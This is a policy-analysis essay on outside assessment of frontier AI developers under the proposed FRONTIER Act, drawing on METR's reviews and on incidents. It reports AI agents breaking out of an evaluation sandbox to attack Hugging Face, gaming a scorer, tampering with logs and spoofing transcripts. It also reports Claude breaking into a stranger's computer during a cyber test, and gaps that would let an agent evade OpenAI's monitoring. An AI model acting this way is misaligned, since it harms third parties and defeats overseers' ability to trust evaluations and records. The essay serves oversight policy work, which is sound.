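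The comparison may also be lopsided, because an IVO could count every benefit, down to time saved on office work, but only the risks of catastrophes above the legal thresholds. Ordinary fraud, or discrimination by an automated system, would not count unless the IVO read "anticipated benefits" as benefits minus everyday harms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a paper Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raises a related concern that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

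Even if everyone agreed on the figures, the standard could let a developer skip cheap precautions. Suppose IVO A is right and a $10 million safeguard would halve the probability of an attack. It would avoid an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year, so it is worth buying. But the IVO need only recommend corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, and this model has already passed. A better test would be whether the developer had adopted every safeguard worth its cost. The IVO would still need to estimate the risk but would no longer have to value the model's total benefits.

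The words "adequate to ensure" leave some room for a stricter approach. An IVO could reasonably conclude that a narrow margin based on guesses does not *ensure* anything, and require the benefits to exceed the risk many times over. It could also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, since the bill requires it to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't require multiplying them. These readings might produce safer decisions, but they also give IVOs more ways to disagree.

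The Under Secretary could reduce the disagreement through the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for. These could set what benefits are compared against, the period to consider and the value of a life. They could also require every IVO to state its estimated range for each probability, which the list of report contents does not. Without these ranges, IVO A could write "acceptable" and IVO B "not acceptable", and readers might never learn that the two disagreed mainly about the number of attackers.

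Some of an IVO's most useful findings would not depend on weighing a model's risks against its benefits. For example, if a quarter of the IVO's testers got past a filter that the developer had described as reliable, both the developer and the government would want to know.

### Leaving the methods to the assessors

Supporters of the bill reply that a law should set the required result and let specialists work out how to test for it. King argues that technical criteria written for today's models will become misguided or stop applying, and that one day the model may be the wrong thing to regulate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in statute. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in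 which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

This argument is persuasive about methods. A ten-trial test of biological knowledge may be useless in two years, and Congress would be slow to replace it. The bill does require some stability, because an applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary for approval. But the plan must explain how the methods will keep pace with the technology, and an IVO whose methods become obsolete loses its licence.

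The reply does not resolve the disagreement between the two IVOs, because they could run identical tests and still differ over how many people will attempt an attack. Requiring a result works best when someone can measure it. A government can limit the smoke from a factory, let the owner choose the equipment, and check the air afterwards, but it can't check whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe was one in 2,000 or one in 200.

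This also weakens the case for competition. King expects each IVO to build a track record that rewards good work, and notes that developers will avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. A developer can judge speed and price after one engagement, but no one can easily judge whether the IVO was right about a rare event. The best evidence would probably come from ordered assessments in which a different IVO tried to reproduce the findings. To build a fair record for each IVO, the Under Secretary would have to order these assessments routinely, not only after something had gone wrong.

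### What changed between June and July

Section 5 developed from section 112 of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that its sponsors released in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Further changes are likely, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals in Congress but finds no clear consensus on what a final law should include.

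| | June draft, section 112 | July bill, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| What the IVO judges | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy |
| Frequency | Twice a year, or more often if the government requires it | Set by the IVO, at least every six months |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the first licence for an IVO with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |
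| Who receives the report | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Under Secretary and developer at the same time |
| What the public gets | Periodic summaries of findings across developers | Summary and redacted copy of each regular report |
| End date | Three years after enactment | None |

The biggest change was to separate compliance checks from adequacy checks. Under the June draft, a single IVO would have done both twice a year for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. In the July bill, the sponsors gave compliance to the annual auditor and reserved the IVO for the largest companies. A developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue but only $3 billion of AI spending over three years would have had its safeguards assessed under the June draft, but would need only the compliance audit under the July bill.

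The separation is incomplete because the developer's post-assessment report must still summarize the IVO's "determination regarding the developer's conformance with its frontier AI framework", although section 5 no longer tells the IVO to make one. That requirement looks like a leftover from June. In practice an IVO would have to look at compliance anyway, because a good safeguard that the developer never switched on does not reduce risk.

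The sponsors also put the steps for responding to a report in a more sensible order. The June draft gave the developer 30 days to send the government its plans and the IVO's opinion of them, and another 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done. Under the July bill, the developer describes its actions before the IVO judges them. For supplemental reports, the government would now wait up to 21 days for the developer's answer and the IVO's opinion, compared with seven under the June draft. Seven days was probably too short for the developer to write a serious plan and the IVO to examine it.

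The June draft required the IVO to judge adequacy separately for each category of catastrophic risk (help with weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, and evading control), while the July bill requires one overall assessment. This fixes a flaw in the June draft, under which a model with $20 billion in expected benefits and an expected loss of $8 billion in each category would have passed all three assessments despite a total expected loss of $24 billion. But separate findings would have shown readers which categories the danger came from. The Under Secretary could restore them by requiring IVOs to report on each category before giving the overall result.

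Removing the end date makes the reviews more worthwhile. Under the June draft, they would have begun a year after enactment and expired two years later, after about four regular reports on each developer. IVOs would have had little reason to invest in staff and methods for so short a period. But the June draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have received the reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill provides no money for the new Under Secretary's work. Five developers would mean at least ten regular reports a year, and someone in the government needs the time and expertise to read them.

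The June draft required a framework to explain how the developer managed catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model would get around oversight. The July bill drops that item and instead requires the IVO to assess internal use directly. This is probably an improvement for the largest developers, because an outsider would examine the practice as well as the written policy. Smaller frontier developers would have no IVO, and their frameworks would only have to describe how they decide whether to use a model internally, not how they control it afterwards. They would still have to send the Under Secretary regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but no outside assessor would have to check the summaries.

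## What voluntary outside assessments have found so far

No American law has yet made a developer undergo an annual third-party audit or a recurring review, so the closest evidence comes from assessments that developers agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the assessments described here, two of them with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

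In these assessments, METR's staff asked whether a developer's evidence supported its claims about risk, whether its safeguards worked, or what had happened in an incident. That work is closer to an IVO's job, and none of the assessments was an Illinois-style compliance audit.

### The October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The section on *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, makes eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that Anthropic would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards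 would probably stop most of the harm from the misalignment it knows about.

Three METR researchers checked this argument in a review they describe as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but it redacted nothing. METR made some small changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

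METR's best guess was that the risk in July was low, as Anthropic had said. But METR believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

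So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. Strong monitoring might still provide some protection when a company trains a better model, but protection that comes from a model's limits disappears as soon as a more capable model arrives.

A compliance auditor would probably have missed this. It could confirm that Anthropic had published the report it promised and run the tests it described, even if the report's argument was weak. An IVO might also have passed the July models, since a model that can't do much harm needs little mitigation to meet the FRONTIER Act's standard. The warning would then appear only in the details of the IVO's report, where a reader looking only for the verdict would not see it.

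After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers therefore had too favourable a view of one of the safeguards they would depend on once the models became more capable. METR couldn't publish the examples, but it could tell readers that they made the monitoring look weaker. Any law that allows redactions could require assessors to say whether the redacted material makes the developer's safeguards look stronger or weaker, which would reveal almost none of the developer's secrets.

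METR published the review on 20 October, 97 days after the date it concerned and seven to eleven weeks after Anthropic finished its own report. The blogger thezvi had already complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the July date was stale. The delay matters more because Anthropic has sped up. Scripps News reported METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. At that rate, 97 days brings about as much progress as 194 days did previously.

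The FRONTIER Act would do little to reduce this kind of delay. An IVO would have to state the period its report covers, but the bill's deadlines for responding and publishing start only when the IVO delivers the report. An IVO could therefore deliver a report on July's models in October and still be on time.

Jurkovic and colleagues do not report that Anthropic changed its safeguards because of the review. They expect the terms of their future work there to differ, since Anthropic has announced a programme that would give independent evaluators more access than they had.

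### What METR's other reviews add

The October review was one of at least five that METR has published on Anthropic's risk reports since the autumn of 2025.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Draft reports, internal material, written answers, staff interviews | METR agreed that risk was very low; both sides revised their documents |
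| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic revised its report; METR reviewed both versions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | METR agreed that risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | METR agreed that risk was low, mainly because of limited capability |
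| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR agreed that risk was low but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they wrote as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own policy. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had both redacted and unredacted drafts.

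In March, METR (2026) reviewed the version of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February, and then a second version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and described the non-public evidence it had received. Publishing both reviews is a good answer to the worry that an assessor will show a developer a draft and soften it in private. METR and Anthropic did exchange comments, but readers can compare the two versions and judge how the exchange affected the review.

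The May review makes the most specific criticisms. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

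METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. An assessor who knows only what the developer provides can't draw on such evidence. A compliance auditor with the survey responses could have caught the miscounted answer, but the other objections concern whether the evidence was adequate.

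METR returned to the same subject 181 days later, about the longest gap the FRONTIER Act would allow between an IVO's reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader who had only the May review would not have known about this shift.

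Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report, so the shift between the two reviews could come partly from the threshold and partly from the models. A recurring reviewer would need to apply both the old and new thresholds to separate the two effects.

METR had much better access for the November review than in October. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. METR's staff disagreed about some of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

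Readers can check very little of the assessment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. For the October review, by contrast, METR had seen one document and Anthropic had redacted nothing. Deeper access seems to come with more secrecy, which is reasonable when the secrets are valuable, but someone other than the assessor and the developer ought to see the full version. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive it.

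### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation of the break-in is the closest thing so far to a triggered review, which is an assessment done in response to an incident rather than on a regular schedule.

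Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their main period of study was 7 to 13 July, according to the summary of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* dates the report to 26 August, 44 days after that period ended, and says the investigators were not paid for the work.

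About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents worked out a cheat for every task in ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

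The outside assessment also changed the explanation for the agents' behaviour. In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first account as agents breaking in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A company that accepted the first explanation would secure the solutions, but this would do little to stop agents that are trying to understand and fool the scorer.

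According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. The systems under test had produced these false records themselves, whereas the usual worry is that employees will alter records. Even an auditor who reads the original test logs would need to ask whether an agent could have written to them.

Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours. Three people working ten-hour days for six days have a total of 180 hours, and they also had the agents' transcripts to study, so they must have sampled the material or used software to search it.

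The investigators did not choose the period either. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that on 19 July, six days after that period ended, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Whoever sets the dates of an incident can leave out the worst part, even without meaning to hide anything, so an assessor in a triggered review should be able to change them.

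OpenAI published its own technical report shortly before METR's. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI planned to strengthen its alignment work, training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. OpenAI announced these steps before METR published, so they should not be credited to METR's published report, though the investigators may have influenced them during their visit. thezvi thought OpenAI's report left the most important questions unanswered and contained little about how the company makes decisions, while METR's was far more revealing. This is one critic's opinion, but inside and outside reports on the same events rarely appear within days of each other.

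METR had called for investigations of this kind soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, before publishing its own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

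### An attack that two reviews missed

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. An outside partner had built the evaluations and misconfigured them, leaving them connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no connection.

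Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

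In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was meant to attack, then tried and failed eight times to leave the task. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model then found somebody else's computer, mistook it for part of the exercise, gained administrator access and collected more passwords.

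METR reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Opus 4.6 in March and again in May. METR could not have considered the January attack either time, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. A reviewer judging the risk of sabotage would surely want to know that the model had broken into a stranger's computer, though the attack might not have changed METR's conclusions, since it involved an early version of the model and Anthropic considers it the least worrying of the four.

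Anthropic's own staff found the gap while preparing transcripts for an outsider to examine. A law could get the same benefit by requiring developers to give assessors a full inventory of test runs before an assessment starts. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

### The test of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI has a system that monitors the AI agents its staff use. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing it with deep access to the company's systems. They found gaps in what the monitoring covered and ways an agent could have avoided it. METR published the results on 22 October, but they describe the situation in July, about three months earlier.

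OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

This is the clearest case of a developer changing something in response to an outside assessment, and the changes are specific enough to check. But METR has not evaluated the patches, so for now the public has only OpenAI's claim that they work. An IVO would have seven days to judge a developer's response, which is enough time to read a description of a repair but probably not to repeat a three-week test. An extra assessment, which the Under Secretary would have the power to order, would be a better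 way to find out whether a repair works.

### The White House accord

The largest voluntary commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump, whose government opposes compulsory rules, signed it on 29 September with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

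The external auditor would assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This goes further than checking that the company followed its procedures, because a filter that staff switched on but that failed would count against the company. The auditor would not judge whether what the company intended was good enough, so a company with the nine-in-ten biological threshold could pass as long as its systems applied that threshold exactly.

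The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed to some in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the deadlines from the White House's statement:

| By when | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
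| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to test against. Illinois's first year has a similar problem. A sensible auditor would spend January commenting on the draft standards, but would then be partly judging its own advice when it audited them.

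The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore reach verdicts that can't be compared. Each would report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas an IVO would report to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say they think the accord adds little.

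The pledge could still be useful if the companies publish what they ask the auditors to do. Six contracts signed within weeks of each other would show how much access and time developers consider reasonable when no law sets either.

### Frequency, depth and volunteers

More frequent reviews helped most where the subject was changing quickly. METR assessed automated research twice, six months apart, and reached noticeably different conclusions. Repeated reviews did not reveal the January attack, which happened before two of METR's reviews but stayed hidden until someone gathered the transcripts. Monthly reviews of the same kind of document would also have missed it. Deep access during a single three-week visit also revealed the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

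METR's reviews are thin evidence for choosing an interval. METR did not test a yearly schedule against a six-monthly one, and the reviews differed in subject and access as well as date. Still, they suggest that a light review every six months could be less worthwhile than a deep one every year, at least for finding problems the developer has overlooked.

The developers' consent affects how far to trust the results. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but let METR publish a harsh judgement of its report. OpenAI let outsiders test its monitoring and publish the gaps they found. Criticism that a developer could have avoided is fairly convincing. Favourable findings are less so, because readers can't know what a veto kept from them. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them critical, and developers blocked two of the critical ones. Readers would see eight reviews, only one of them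 critical.

A legal duty might improve access, because a developer could no longer refuse, but it might also make access worse, because the developer's lawyers would have more reason to keep answers short if a bad report could lead to a penalty. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions for the March review, when the company risked little except embarrassment.

These cases also don't show whether two assessors would agree, because METR was involved in all of them. In every review of Anthropic where METR gave an overall verdict, it agreed that the risk was low, whatever its complaints about the evidence. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor tells a developer that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

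Voluntary assessments also miss the companies that don't take part. The widest so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside a company could start running outside its control. METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. A compulsory review would make the most difference at companies like xAI, about which these assessments provide almost no information.

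## Setting the interval and the events that trigger an extra review

The voluntary assessments so far give little evidence about how often outsiders should look, but simple arithmetic can narrow the choice. Suppose an assessor examines a developer every *T* months, and each set of findings takes *L* months to publish. On the day of publication the findings are already *L* months old. They keep ageing until the next set replaces them, by which time they are *T* + *L* months old. Their average age is therefore *T*/2 + *L*. With a one-month lag, the figures are:

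| Months between reviews | Average age of the latest finding | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The same figures show how long after an event the first outside report on it appears. The report appears one month after an incident on the last day of the review period, but a full interval plus that month after an incident on the following day.

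Extra reviews bring diminishing returns. Going from one review a year to two cuts the average age by three months. Going from two to four cuts it by only another month and a half, although it adds twice as many reviews.

A one-month lag is also optimistic, because the developer's 30 days to publish would leave the assessor no time to write the report. METR's October review of Anthropic took 97 days. With a three-month lag, findings from six-monthly reviews would be six months old on average, the same as findings from yearly reviews with no lag. A deadline for delivering the report, which both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act lack, could therefore do as much to keep findings current as doubling the number of reviews.

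### How much changes between reviews

Whether a seven-month-old finding is still useful depends on how fast the models change. METR measures this with a model's *time horizon*. It gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

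The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, or roughly tenfold in a year and threefold in six months. A finding from a yearly review can be up to 13 months old, by which point time horizons would have grown twelvefold. With six-monthly reviews, they would have grown nearly fourfold by the time a finding reached its greatest age.

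Time horizons are growing faster than they used to. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. At that pace, horizons grew about 3.6-fold in a year. They now grow that much in under seven months, so a review every six or seven months allows about as much change between reviews as a yearly review used to. The estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell just as abruptly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, put it at eight months in November 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February the estimate was 4.7 months. A legislature that had based a review interval on the November figure would have been relying on an outdated estimate three months later.

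The time horizon is only a rough guide to risk. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The horizon also varies by subject, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. It does not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Danger also may not grow at the same rate as the horizon. A model that can finish nine-tenths of an attack may cause no harm, so the risk could stay flat through several doublings of the horizon and then rise sharply.

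Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real work. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on that length. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of 27 hours.

But the rate of growth matters more than the level when choosing an interval. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could manage at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth at 80% success, and the kinds of task may also have changed. Even so, a yearly review of how OpenAI uses AI internally would have missed a large change. The amount of use can change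 even faster. The median researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices, rose 62% between September and October.

### Two test networks in eight months

AISI also tests hacking on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

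According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over.

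The result does not show that the models could break into any well-run company, because AISI had turned off their safeguards and no person or AI was responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that an important Windows protection was off and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But an adequacy review has to start from what a model can do, and that had changed a great deal. A yearly review completed in March 2026 could have truthfully stated that no model had beaten even the small network, and this would have remained the latest finding until spring 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

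Tests also go out of date. If an IVO needed five months to build a test like Zero Energy, it would use up most of a six-month interval, and the next model might make the test useless. With shorter intervals, assessors would be more likely to reuse old tests, which is a poor way to find new abilities.

Progress also comes in jumps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of hacking skills on real software and hardware, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A doubling time describes smooth growth, so it doesn't show jumps like these. If a review's cut-off falls a week before such a release, its findings are out of date almost immediately.

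### One year at an invented developer

Suppose a developer large enough to fall under both designs makes two minor releases and one major one in 2030. It also has a serious incident in April, when a customer gets past its biological filter, and in September it raises the threshold at which its framework requires extra safeguards.

We assume that scheduled reports cover the period to the end of June or December and reach their first reader a month later. For off-schedule reports, we assume that the developer tells the IVO about every event on the day it happens. The IVO takes two weeks to decide whether an earlier conclusion still holds, then uses the full seven days the FRONTIER Act would allow for reporting. We also assume it decides that its earlier conclusions still hold after the minor releases.

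| Event | Annual audit | Six-monthly review | Six-monthly review with triggered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor release, 10 February | 31 January 2031 | 31 July | 31 July |
| Serious incident, 20 April | 31 January 2031 | 31 July | 11 May |
| Major release, 15 June | 31 January 2031 | 31 July | 6 July |
| Framework change, 1 September | 31 January 2031 | 31 January 2031 | 22 September |
| Minor release, 10 November | 31 January 2031 | 31 January 2031 | 31 January 2031 |
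| Average wait | 221 days | 111 days | 63 days |

The average wait for a report matters less than what the developer does during it. After the April incident, the developer's next big decision is the June release. With triggered reports, the government would hear from the IVO five weeks before that release. With only six-monthly reviews, the report would come six weeks after the release, when customers might already be using a more capable model with the same broken filter. Under the annual audit, the developer would make two more releases and weaken its framework before any outsider reported on the incident.

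The dates also make the annual audit look better than it is. The Illinois auditor's report would go to the developer first, and the state and the public might not see even a redacted copy until 2 March 2031. Even then, the auditor might not have mentioned the incident or questioned the new threshold, since the audit does not have to cover either.

The triggered dates depend on prompt notice from the developer, which the FRONTIER Act would not require. If the IVO learned of the incident two months late, its report would come in July, after the major release.

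### Choosing the triggers

It would be safer to agree in advance on a list of events that automatically trigger a review. Releases of more capable models, serious incidents and changes that loosen a framework are obvious candidates. The list should also include the first wide use of a new model inside the company, which may come months before its release.

An announcement by OpenAI in August is an example of what could be a useful trigger. OpenAI said that Astra, then an upcoming model, had performed well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The announcement had a clear date and came before release, when an outsider could still have influenced the safeguards.

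If a rule relied on such announcements, a developer could delay the review by delaying the test. A better rule would time the review from an event the developer cannot easily postpone, such as the first day that staff outside the research team use the model. The developer would then have a reason to test early, because delaying the test would no longer delay the review.

A law could also require a review after a set amount of change. If it required one whenever time horizons tripled, reviews would come about every 5.7 months at the present pace and every 10 months at the older one, with no need to amend the law. But nobody could say with confidence when a model had tripled its predecessor's horizon, because the top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 11 times the bottom. A jump from 14% to 63% on a fixed set of challenges would be much harder to dispute.

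Triggers can also be too sensitive. A developer might adjust its models every week, and a full review each time would be excessive. For small changes, the IVO could state in writing whether any conclusion in the last report depends on something that has changed. Most of these statements would be short, and they would provide a record if the IVO turned out to be wrong.

Without a release trigger, a developer that knew a review covered events up to 30 June could release a risky model on 1 July and get the longest possible wait before review. The reviewer could discourage this by choosing a random cut-off date within each half-year. The average wait, before any lag, would rise only from 3 months to 3.5. But two reviews could then fall almost a year apart, which the FRONTIER Act's six-month maximum would not allow, so the reviewer would have to use shorter windows.

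### The case against looking more often

More frequent reviews are likely to be shallower. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is 44 person-weeks for one subject at one company. Suppose an assessor had the same 44 person-weeks for a whole year, and each review required five of them for arranging access and catching up. A single yearly review would leave 39 person-weeks for the assessment itself. Two reviews would leave 17 each, and four would leave 6 each.

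Light reviews can take longer to find a problem than deep ones, even if they happen more often. If each review has a chance *p* of finding a hidden fault, the average wait is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *L*, which becomes the earlier formula when *p* is 1. Suppose a deep yearly review has an 80% chance of finding the fault and a light six-monthly review has a 30% chance. With a one-month lag, the average wait would be 10 months with yearly reviews and 18 months with six-monthly ones. The light review would need a 50% chance of finding the fault to match the yearly review's average.

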